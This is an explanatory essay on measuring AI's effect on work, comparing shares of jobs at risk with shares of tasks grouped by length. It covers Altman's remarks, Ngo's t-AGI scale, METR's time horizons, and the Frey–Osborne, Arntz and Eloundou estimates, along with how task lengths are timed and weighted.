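# Measuring AI's effect on work by the length of tasks it can do, rather than by the share of jobs it replaces

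## Counting jobs or counting tasks by length

There are two main ways to estimate how much human work artificial intelligence (AI) can take over. One is to estimate the share of jobs that AI will replace. The other is to break work into tasks, group them by how long they take a person, and estimate the share of each group that AI can complete. The same AI system can look almost harmless by the first measure and very disruptive by the second, so anyone who reads or produces such an estimate needs to know which measure it uses.

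On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for counting tasks by length. Fridman had asked how much of YouTube would be AI-generated within five years. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman replied that people tend to ask what percentage of current jobs AI will replace outright. He preferred to ask about five-second, five-minute and five-hour tasks, and "maybe even the five-day tasks, how many of those can AI do?" He expected AI to remain a tool that handles longer and longer tasks, while people work more efficiently and at a higher level of abstraction. He thought most YouTube videos might use AI in production while a person still thought them up and directed them.

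At the time, AI could do almost none of the longer tasks on that scale. A few minutes later Altman said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could sometimes split a longer job into steps and carry them out, but that this worked "not very often". He also gave no method for answering his question. A method would need a rule for what counts as one task, a person whose working time defines a five-minute task, and a standard for the AI's result.

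### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is a coherent piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as drafting a letter or fixing a jammed printer. The work has to be coherent because otherwise anyone could make a task longer by adding more of the same. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, treats 1,000 hour-long maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Debugging a complicated program can be a single long task, because each repair may reveal a fault that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier work.

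A job is the set of tasks an employer pays one worker to do, and an occupation is a group of similar jobs. For example, the person at the front desk of a particular school has a job. Secretaries and administrative assistants form an occupation, which had about 1.94 million employees in the United States in 2024, excluding those in legal, medical and executive roles.

That figure appears in *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive*, an entry in O*NET, the free database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. The database holds over 900 occupation profiles and more than 19,000 task statements, according to its *Overview*. The secretaries' entry lists about thirty tasks, from answering telephones and keeping calendars to ordering supplies and coordinating conferences. It doesn't give the length of any of them, though a call may take two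 minutes and a conference may take days to organise. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* that O*NET records how often workers do each task, but that no public dataset records how long a single instance takes.

Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or speed up a job's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The best-known definition is from Eloundou and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They counted a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, either alone or with extra software built on it. If a secretary needs twenty minutes to write a routine letter and could write an equally good one in eight with ChatGPT, then writing routine letters is an exposed task, even in an office that bans ChatGPT.

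A task's exposure score doesn't show whether AI will automate the task or augment the person doing it, because either could halve the time it takes. In automation, AI does the task and no person works on the result, as when software reads and files incoming mail. In augmentation, AI helps a person who still does part of the task, as when a secretary corrects an AI draft before sending it.

### Three meanings of "time horizon"

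Altman spoke of AI working over longer "time horizons", a phrase that often confuses people. In research on AI capability, an AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a competent person needs without AI. An AI with a two-hour horizon at the 50% rate should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

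A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. Many people misread it as the time an AI can run unattended, and METR (2026) puts this misreading first in a list of clarifications. AI systems that finish a task usually do so much faster than a person would, so a two-hour task may take the AI only a fraction of that time. An AI can also run all night on a task that a person would finish in a morning, but this doesn't make its time horizon longer.

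Forecasters use the same phrase for a calendar date. A claim that AI will do something "within five years" has a horizon of five years, but the tasks might take seconds or weeks. Altman used both kinds of time in his 2024 answer, when he mentioned jobs that AI might do in five years and then tasks that take five hours. A complete forecast needs both the length of the tasks and the date by which AI will do them.

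### Ngo's scale of general intelligence

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, had proposed grading AI by task length the year before. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a post from 2023, he objected to treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental work, as a line that a system either has or has not crossed. He suggested a scale. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. His examples run from one second to one year:

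| Time the expert gets | Tasks the AI would need to do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering quick trivia, recognising objects in images, telling whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, most white-collar tasks, such as diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing a new app, reviewing a scientific paper |
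| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thought people can almost always divide longer projects into parts that do not require knowledge of the whole. He judged that the systems of the time were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

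He also gave reasons to expect long tasks to be especially hard for AI. Staying coherent over time is difficult even for people. The longer a language model works, the further it drifts from the material it trained on. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and more time, so developers can gather fewer examples. Length should predict failure across many kinds of work if these reasons are right and developers don't find ways around them. Otherwise, length is only one source of difficulty among several.

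Ngo sets a pass mark at each task length, which a system either meets or doesn't. Altman asks for a share, which can rise gradually from a tenth to nine tenths without crossing a set threshold. Ngo also considers only cognitive tasks, whereas Altman asked about the whole economy, including physical work such as plumbing.

The word "most" is important in Ngo's definition. *Where is my ten minute AGI*, from the research group Epoch AI, repeats Tamay Besiroglu's observation that a time-horizon analysis based on chess would have credited the AI of the early 1990s with horizons of hours or days. Those machines could do almost nothing except play chess, so nobody would have called them one-day AGIs. Anyone reporting a time horizon therefore needs to say which tasks it covers, and a long horizon in a single field is weak evidence about work in general.

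### Altman's estimate of 30 to 40 percent

In Berlin in September 2025, an interviewer for the publisher Axel Springer asked Sam Altman what percentage of today's jobs would disappear in the foreseeable future. In the edited English text of the interview, *When Sam Altman Predicts a 'Superintelligence' Might Arrive* (2025), he gives no such percentage. He said that many existing jobs would go away entirely and that new ones would replace them, but that he found it more useful to think about the percentage of tasks. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes him as saying he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy "in the not very distant future".

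Altman's 40% figure changed as others reported it. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI could replace 40% of human tasks* (2025) attached the year 2030 to it, a date Altman had given in a separate answer about superintelligence. Nigam's *AI could replace 40 per cent of jobs and reach superintelligence* changed the tasks to jobs, the reading Altman had tried to avoid.

Even in his own words, the estimate is hard to use. It gives no firm date and doesn't mention task length, although a month earlier, in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, he had described GPT-5 by its ability on "3-minute, 5-minute, 1-hour tasks". It is also unclear whether he meant 30% to 40% of the number of tasks or of the hours people spend on them, and those two shares can differ enormously.

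To illustrate the size of the gap, suppose an administrator works 160 hours a month, in eight-hour days, on tasks of Altman's four lengths. AI can complete all of the five-second tasks, nine in ten of the five-minute tasks, a quarter of the five-hour tasks and none of the five-day tasks.

| Task length | Tasks in the month | Hours they take | Tasks AI can complete | Hours those tasks take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
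| 5 seconds | 7,200 | 10 | 7,200 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 50 | 540 | 45 |
| 5 hours | 12 | 60 | 3 | 15 |
| 5 days | 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7,813 | 160 | 7,743 | 70 |

In this example month, AI can complete 99% of the tasks, which account for 44% of the hours. If replacing a job means doing all of it, AI can replace 0% of the job, because nine five-hour tasks and the five-day task still need a person. A headline could accurately report any of these three figures.

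Real occupations show the same effect on a smaller scale. *GPTs are GPTs* gives a task half weight if it is not central to the occupation. By that method, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, including planning treatments, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working time. Therapists spend most of the rest working with clients, where a language model is of little use.

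### The case for each count

The argument for counting jobs starts from the fact that people lose their income when they lose their jobs. A worker whose employer automates a third of her tasks may end up with more interesting work or with no work, and she cannot know which from the fraction alone. Governments plan by occupation for much the same reason. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes employment, projections, earnings and training requirements for each occupation. For secretaries and administrative assistants, it projects a decline of 1% or more between 2024 and 2034, along with about 202,800 openings, most of which must come from people leaving. A college can use that projection to decide how many places to offer, but knowing that AI can now complete most five-minute tasks would help it very little.

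Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that task-based exposure scores were not designed to tell policymakers, on their own, which workers need protection or which regions are at risk. A task list also omits much of what makes up a job, such as tacit knowledge, relationships and the way one piece of work leads into the next. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their own analysis would be largely invalid if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people do most of the work in an occupation. A count of filled jobs does not depend on such a breakdown, but many forecasts of the share of jobs at risk do, because they start from judgments about tasks.

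The argument for counting tasks is that technology takes over work piece by piece, which shows up late in job counts. The best historical evidence is a 2003 study by David Autor and colleagues, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues summarise. Between 1960 and 1998, American work shifted from routine tasks towards analytical and interpersonal ones. Nearly all of that shift happened within occupations and industries, rather than through people changing occupations. Someone who tracked only job titles and head counts would have missed most of computers' effect on office work.

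In the example month, if AI improves until it can complete nine of the twelve five-hour tasks, the hours within its reach rise from 70 to 100, but the number of jobs it can fully replace stays at zero. An office with ten such administrators might still decide it needs fewer of them, and the job count would then fall abruptly after a long period without change. Whether the office cuts posts depends on how much checking the AI's work requires and how much more work the office wants done, neither of which a task count measures.

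Sorting tasks by length improves on a plain percentage, which gives routing an envelope the same weight as organising a conference. It also shows the length at which AI starts to fail, and repeated measurements show how quickly that length is changing. The essay *How to game the METR plot* objects to many of the conclusions people draw from METR's measurements, but still calls long tasks a better guide to the effects of automation than accuracy scores are.

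The length of tasks an AI can do does not convert directly into a number of jobs, though. METR warns that an AI with an eight-hour time horizon could not do every job with an eight-hour day. Its tests are mainly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, and it measures their length by how long they take people who are new to the problem. Most jobs involve dealing with other people, and experienced workers rely on context that a newcomer would need weeks to learn.

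## How the share of jobs at risk is calculated

To produce a figure such as "47% of jobs are at risk", a researcher chooses a list of occupations, rates how much of each one machines could do, sets a cut-off above which an occupation is "at risk", and counts the people who work in the occupations above it. Rating the occupations takes far more effort than setting the cut-off, but moving the cut-off can change the result just as much.

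A hypothetical town has 1,000 workers in three occupations. AI can do 45% of a receptionist's tasks, 55% of a bookkeeper's and 90% of a transcriber's.

| Job | Workers | Tasks AI can do | At risk with a 40% cut-off? | With a 50% cut-off? | With a 60% cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | 500 | 45% | Yes | No | No |
| Bookkeeper | 300 | 55% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transcriber | 200 | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
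| Share of jobs at risk | | | 100% | 50% | 20% |

The AI is the same in every column and can do 57% of a worker's tasks on average, but depending on the cut-off, a newspaper could report that it threatens everyone in the town, half of them or a fifth. A cut-off can also hide progress and then exaggerate it. With the cut-off at 60%, the share of jobs at risk would stay at 20% while AI went from doing 45% of a receptionist's tasks to 59%, then jump to 70% once AI could do 60%.

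### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which covered 702 occupations from O*NET, or about 97% of US employment. With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt most sure about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming enough data was available, and a 0 if not. According to Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019), 37 of the 70 got a 1.

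A statistical classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, then rated the whole list. Its inputs were nine O*NET ratings of what each occupation demands, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. Frey and Osborne chose them to represent three things that machines did badly at the time: handling objects in awkward surroundings, creative work, and dealing with people. The classifier combined the nine ratings into one number, *f*, which was higher the more an occupation resembled those labelled 1. It then turned *f* into a probability:

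P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an *f* of 2 gives 88%.

To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and compared its predictions for the other half with their own labels. They did this for 100 random splits. The classifier's average score was 0.89, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. This is good evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right. For example, Coelli and Borland object to the label of 1 (automatable) for accountants and auditors, whose O*NET tasks include interpreting an organisation's accounts and interviewing its staff.

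In the last step, Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70%. These occupations made up 47% of US employment. Another 19% was in medium-risk occupations, and 33% was in occupations with a probability below 30%. The 47% therefore includes every worker in any occupation with a probability above 70% that machines could do all of it. Readers can easily mistake the figure for the share of all work that machines could do, or for the share of jobs in which machines could do 70% of the tasks.

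The method does not require a cut-off of 70%. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of workers at risk using other cut-offs, and got 64% with a cut-off of 50% and 31% with a cut-off of 90%.

### Why Arntz and colleagues got 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that 9% of US jobs were at risk. They started from Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores, without collecting new opinions about what machines could do, and kept the 70% cut-off. But they scored each worker individually instead of giving everyone in an occupation the same score.

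Arntz and colleagues used data from PIAAC, a survey of adult skills in which workers in many countries report what they do at work. They first gave each American worker in the survey Frey and Osborne's score for that worker's occupation. They then estimated how the scores varied with the tasks workers reported and with other characteristics such as education, income and sex, and used the resulting equation to predict a score for each worker. Based on occupation alone, most workers' scores were very high or very low. The predicted scores were closer to the middle, and only 9% of workers had a score of 70% or higher.

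Arntz and colleagues explain the drop from 47% to 9% by noting that work varies within an occupation, and that many people in "high-risk" occupations do things that are hard to automate. Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92% probability of automation, but only 4% of them do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks had a probability of 98%, and 24% of them work with neither. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage attribute a fall from 38% to 9% to the variety of tasks within occupations, so the rest of the gap, from 47% to 38%, has other causes.

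The retail example fits that explanation poorly. If 96% of salespeople work with others, they are much alike in this respect, and the problem is that 92% was too high for nearly all of them. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, also found it hard to believe that truck drivers' tasks differ enough to explain such a large gap. They objected to including personal characteristics in the equation, because a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi would then have a safer job than a man who has driven one for decades, though a self-driving car would replace either of them.

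Coelli and Borland think that most of the gap comes from grouping occupations together. The survey data places workers in broad occupational groups, so several of Frey and Osborne's scores could apply to each person. Suppose that one group contains two occupations of equal size, with scores of 95% and 15%. Frey and Osborne would count half of the group as at risk. A model that doesn't distinguish between the two occupations would give everyone a score of about 55%, which is below the cutoff, so nobody would count as at risk.

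Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, tested how the statistical model affects the results. They asked 35 experts in Austria whether technology would take over the characteristic tasks of 100 common occupations to a significant degree within ten years, and linked the answers to PIAAC data on individual workers. With yes-or-no labels, which Frey and Osborne had also used, the risk scores clustered near the top and bottom of the scale, and a large group was at high risk. When they instead used the share of experts who had said yes, most scores fell in the middle and few were high. The ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed.

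Both versions included the tasks that individual workers reported, so variety within occupations can't explain why the results differed. This is the most direct evidence on the dispute, although it comes from a small survey with a differently worded question. It suggests that the drop from 47% to 9% reflects how researchers spread scores between 0 and 100% more than what machines can do.

The cut-off matters especially when most scores are in the middle. Osborne and Frey quote a later study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that scored 14% of jobs above 70% and another 32% between 50% and 70%. With a cut-off of 50%, the share of jobs at risk would have been 46% in the OECD study and 64% in Frey and Osborne's own, so the two studies differ by much less than their headline figures suggest.

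### Exposure at the 10% and 50% cut-offs

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues graded each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes. They graded a task E1 if the model could do this alone, E2 if it would need extra software, and E0 if it couldn't do it either way. To score an occupation, they usually added the share of its tasks graded E1 to half the share graded E2. For example, if an occupation has twenty equally weighted tasks, four of them E1 and ten E2, its score is (4 + 5) / 20, or 45%.

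They found that about 80% of US workers were in occupations scoring at least 10%, and about 19% were in occupations scoring at least 50%. Both figures come from the same ratings.

The weight given to E2 tasks makes as much difference as the cut-off:

| Weight of tasks that need extra software | Average score of an occupation | Workers in occupations with a score of about 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
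| None | 14% | 3% |
| Half | 30% | 19% |
| Full | 46% | 49% |

The 3% is for language models on their own, and the 49% applies only if somebody builds all the software the raters had in mind. The phrase "half of their tasks" is misleading for the middle row, which counts each task that needs extra software as half a task. An occupation in which every task needs extra software therefore scores 50%.

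These results also use two separate 50% thresholds, one for the time saved on a task and one for the share of tasks in an occupation. Eloundou and colleagues call the time threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it partly because raters could interpret it easily. The raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. GPT-4 also graded the tasks, and its grades matched the human grades only about two-thirds of the time, though the two sets of scores were closer once averaged by occupation.

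Changing the question also changed which workers appeared to be at risk. Frey and Osborne, who considered robots as well as software, found that low-paid occupations had the highest probabilities of automation. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure to language models tended to rise with pay, so two estimates could give the same percentage of jobs at risk but count largely different workers.

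### Measures of actual use

All these figures depend on someone's judgement of what machines could do. Researchers can instead use data from AI companies to count the tasks people use AI for. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of jobs in its first set of data, from January 2025. When it pooled the data from its reports up to January 2026, the figure was 49% (Anthropic, 2026).

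Part of the rise from 36% to 49% may come from pooling several samples, because a task missing from one sample may turn up in the next even if people's habits stay the same. The 49% also uses a different cut-off, a quarter of tasks, from the 19% of workers in *GPTs are GPTs*, so the two figures can't be compared. A task can count towards an occupation's total even if most people in that occupation have never used Claude for it, or if Claude does it badly. But the figure leaves out everything people do with other companies' AI.

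*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) describes a 2025 measure by Tomlinson and colleagues, which uses 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024. Each occupation gets an "AI applicability score", which is higher if people successfully use Copilot for a broad share of the occupation's work activities. Telemarketers score 0.40 and roofers 0.01. The measure ranks occupations but doesn't set a score above which a job counts as at risk, so someone would have to choose a cut-off to calculate the share of jobs at risk.

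An occupation can rank very differently depending on what a measure counts. Frey and Osborne gave roofers a 90% probability of automation, partly because they expected construction work to move into factories where robots could do it. Roofers come near the bottom of the Copilot ranking because a chatbot is almost no use for roofing.

### How the early forecasts have fared

Occupations that researchers rated as high-risk have generally grown more slowly than others, but they have not disappeared. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* compared jobs in 21 countries over about a decade. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones, and total employment rose in all 21 countries.

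*Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, compares US employment in the occupations it gives as having the highest and lowest risk on Frey and Osborne's list. Between 2013 and the end of 2021, employment grew by 16.4% for insurance underwriters, the highest-risk occupation, and fell by 8.9% for recreational therapists, the lowest-risk one. Two occupations prove little, but ITIF also found only a weak correlation, 0.26, between risk and job loss across the whole list.

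Coelli and Borland ran a stricter test of Frey and Osborne's scores, using US data from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest. An occupation with a 100% probability of automation grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of zero. But economists already knew that computers tend to replace routine work. When Coelli and Borland accounted for how routine and how manual each occupation was, the gap shrank to 2.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The scores therefore added little to what economists could already predict from the kind of work each occupation involved.

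The most recent check covers 2019 to 2024, a period that includes the pandemic. Broady and colleagues found that employment fell by an average of 3% in 36 high-risk occupations and 6% in a moderate-risk group. These averages can mislead because they give small occupations the same weight as large ones. Among the high-risk occupations, employment fell by 51% for telemarketers while it rose by 131% for fashion models. Without fashion models, the average fall in the high-risk group would be about 6%, the same as in the moderate-risk group.

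Frey and Osborne reply that job counts can't refute them, because they never forecast job losses. In their 2018 article they say that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and that it estimated what was technically possible over an unspecified number of years. They had already written in the 2013 paper that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and had listed cheap labour, regulation and public resistance as reasons why automation might be slow. But in the same paper they also wrote that high-risk jobs could be automated "relatively soon", perhaps within a decade or two, and described the probabilities as a rough timeline. This gave readers some reason to treat the 47% as a forecast, though the two decades have not yet passed.

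An estimate of technical feasibility can still be wrong about the technology. Osborne and Frey cite waiters as a case their classifier got right. Their experts had labelled the occupation as impossible to automate, but the classifier rated it as automatable, and in 2016 a restaurant chain without waiters opened. This is weak support for the classifier, because a restaurant can do without waiters by changing its service, without a machine that does all of a waiter's tasks.

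Creative work is a clearer test of the 2013 ratings, and they now look less accurate there. Frey and Osborne thought highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated in the coming decades, and gave a subtle joke as an example of something a computer would struggle to make. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gorenz and Schwarz in which people rated ChatGPT 3.5's jokes as at least as funny as jokes by humans. The Copilot scores are high for writing, editing and programming, but Frey and Osborne rated many occupations that do such work as relatively safe.

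## Listing tasks by length, timing them and judging them done

A rater can call a task exposed to AI without knowing whether it takes a minute or a week, but an estimate based on task length requires deciding where one task ends and the next begins, how much weight each task gets, how long it takes a person, and what counts as finishing it. Some of these choices can change the estimate severalfold even when the AI is the same.

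### Where one task ends and the next begins

METR does not count work as one long task if people could easily split it into independent parts, as with the 1,000 maths problems. Searching ten million words of text for a few facts is a short task, even if it would take one person weeks, because a developer can divide the text and have many copies of an AI search the pieces at once.

O*NET uses the word "task" differently. Each entry in its *Task Statements* file describes a type of work, such as coordinating conferences, whatever its size. The same entry covers a half-day meeting for ten people and a congress that takes months to arrange. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports that when Anthropic sorted conversations by O*NET task, it could not tell a report that takes five minutes from one that takes five days. An analyst who starts from O*NET therefore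 has to collect real examples of each type of work before timing anything.

How finely an analyst divides work into tasks can change the result, even when everyone agrees on the total hours. In the example month, the administrator's five-day task takes 40 hours. Suppose the task is to organize a conference, and an analyst lists it as 480 five-minute steps, such as emailing a hotel or checking when a speaker arrives. An AI that can do every task of up to five minutes, and nothing longer, could do 37.5% of the month's work by hours if the conference is listed as one task, and 62.5% if it is listed as 480.

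The split is fair only if someone could do each step without knowing about the others, which is rarely true of conferences. The size of the room depends on the guest list, and the guest list may depend on which speakers accept. Mistakes also add up. If the AI gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrects, its chance of getting all 480 steps right is 0.99^480, or less than 1%.

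Very short tasks are usually fragments of something larger. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced METR's time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, judged that a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project. The shortest tasks that could be worth paying for on their own took about an hour.

They still needed shorter tasks to test early models, so they wrote 66 that take a person between one and 30 seconds. In one, the AI has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. They deliberately left out the work of learning the background. An AI that passes these tasks can make quick decisions once someone has set up the question, but that is weak evidence that it could handle a project with thousands of such decisions.

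### Weighting by number, hours or pay

Whoever lists the tasks must then decide how much each one counts. This decision makes a large difference in any job with many short tasks and a few long ones, as in the invented example month. The table shows the share of that month an AI covers if it can do every task up to a certain length.

| Longest tasks the AI can do | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
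|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 92.2% | 6.3% |
| 5 minutes | 99.8% | 37.5% |
| 5 hours | 99.99% | 75% |
| 5 days | 100% | 100% |

An AI that can do tasks of up to five minutes can already do almost all tasks by number. Raising that limit to five hours adds less than a fifth of a percentage point to the share of tasks it can do, but doubles the share of hours.

A plain count also ignores how much each task matters. Anthropic gives the example of a software developer who uses Claude to write ten changes to a program in one day, of which nine are small documentation updates and one is a critical infrastructure change. Weighting tasks by hours would help if the critical change took longest, but it would undervalue a ten-minute decision that matters more than a week of routine work.

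Another option is to weight by pay. This gives the same answer as weighting by hours if everyone in the calculation earns the same hourly wage, but can give a different one if wages vary. Suppose an office employs one administrator at $25 an hour and one lawyer at $100, each for 160 hours a month. AI can do 60 of the administrator's hours and 16 of the lawyer's, which is 24% of the hours but 15.5% of the wages. If AI could instead do 16 of the administrator's hours and 60 of the lawyer's, the share of hours would still be 24%, but the share of wages would be 32%.

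In its calculations for the whole economy, Anthropic weights each task by the share of an occupation's time spent on it, multiplied by that occupation's share of all US wages. This values every hour within an occupation equally, so an hour a manager spends filing counts as much as an hour spent negotiating.

A task's price is a poor proxy for its length. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance software jobs, listed with what clients paid for them. METR reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, though one would expect better-paid jobs to take longer and AI to fail at them more often. METR's researcher could not explain the result.

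When scoring results, METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of 16 similar puzzles therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This keeps near-copies from dominating the result, but the weights don't reflect how often people do each kind of work. An AI that passes half of METR's tasks can't necessarily do half of a programmer's tasks, or the work that fills half of a programmer's hours.

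The right weighting depends on the purpose of the estimate. Counting each task equally suits an estimate of how many requests an office will send to an AI. Weighting tasks by hours suits an estimate of how much time AI could free up, and weighting them by pay suits an estimate of its effect on labour costs. For most questions about work, hours are the best starting point.

### What the data show about working time

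The hours column is much harder to fill in for a real occupation. O*NET's *Task Ratings* don't show how long each task takes or what share of the week it fills.

The frequencies that O*NET does record can be badly misleading on their own. Suppose a secretary answers 20 two-minute calls a day and organises one conference a year, which takes four weeks. Over 240 working days, the 4,800 calls take 160 hours in total, the same as the one conference.

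To fill the gap, Anthropic gave Claude the list of tasks for each occupation and asked it to estimate how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each, then scaled the answers to fit a full week. Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. These figures are plausible, but Anthropic had no record of programmers' actual weeks to check them against.

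Even perfect figures for the share of time spent on each type of work would not show how long individual tasks take. A programmer could spend 23% of the week on one difficult change or on fifty small repairs, and an AI might manage all of the repairs but fail at the difficult change. To work out how much time goes to tasks of each length, a researcher would need both the share of time spent on each type of work and the length of the individual tasks.

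AI companies have millions of records of people using AI, and these records contain individual pieces of work. But people mostly give AI tasks they expect it to handle, so the records leave out much of the work most needed to estimate AI's limits.

Tasks in test suites, by contrast, have known lengths, but the suites' designers chose them to test AI rather than drawing them at random from anyone's working week. The suites may also leave out the longest work. METR (2026), in an analysis of how its modelling choices affect its results, reports that its mostly software-based suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Altman's five-day tasks, at 40 working hours each, are longer than any of these.

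The choice of test tasks affects estimated time horizons even within one field. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised or removed some of the old ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR attributed most of the changes to the new mix of tasks and to chance variation between runs.

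### Timing people

The most direct way to find out how long a task takes is to pay people to do it without AI and time them. For their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Most of the people they timed on the longer tasks were outside professionals who averaged about five years' experience. These professionals worked in the same software environment as the AI and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

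METR then combines the times from successful attempts at each task into one length. It uses the geometric mean, which for two times is the square root of their product. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the arithmetic mean is two and a half, or 25% more. METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean would raise the average in its own data by about the same percentage.

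METR prefers the geometric mean because it predicts AI success better and is less affected by a few very slow people. But estimating a share of working time from a test of AI requires the arithmetic mean, because the geometric mean understates total hours when people's times vary. If 100 people do a task, half in one hour each and half in four, they spend 250 hours on it, but multiplying the geometric mean by 100 gives only 200.

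Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another in four and a half, and the third gives up after seven. METR would record a length of three hours, though the third attempt shows that some professionals need more than seven. This problem is worst for long tasks, on which people often failed more than half the time.

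Kwa and colleagues left out failed human attempts because some people lacked the right expertise and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to something more profitable. When the researchers scored people the way they score AI, counting failures, the people had a 50% time horizon of only about an hour and a half, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues considered that figure artificially low. A fairer method might treat a failed seven-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than seven hours, which would raise METR's estimates of how long its tasks take.

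Lack of context has the opposite effect, which can be much larger. Kwa and colleagues timed METR's own maintainers and outside contractors as they fixed some real faults in METR's code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A maintainer fixed a crash caused by a missing folder in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. Another fault took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes.

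The comparison covers only a handful of faults, but it shows that a task's measured length depends heavily on who is timed. The AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and the models failed at it in all of about 30 attempts. An employer who read that AI could do "five-minute tasks" would expect too much if she took this to mean tasks that her own experienced staff do in five minutes.

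Short tasks are also hard to time accurately. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On tasks of a few seconds, METR's usual set-up would have added more time than the work took, so METR built a separate web page that started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when the person answered.

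METR's analysis of its modelling choices confirmed that all these lengths are noisy. METR estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When no one has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily take two hours or thirty.

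METR timed people on five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite listed at eight hours or more. The other 26 have only estimates, and some of them are probably in this group because someone guessed too high. These overestimates raise the listed lengths of long tasks, while leaving out failures lowers them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Timing people who work without AI is also becoming harder. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a new experiment on how AI affects software developers' speed. Participants have to do some of their work without AI, and more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do that. Those who still agree may be the people AI helps least, so their times may not represent the profession.

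### Asking workers or AI models for estimates

It is much cheaper to ask workers how long their tasks take, or would take without AI, and a survey can cover occupations in which paid trials would be impractical. But people are only moderately good at estimating. Anthropic compared developers' recorded estimates for a set of software jobs with the time they then spent. The rank correlation was 0.50, where 1 would mean the estimates put the jobs in exactly the right order, although these developers knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took.

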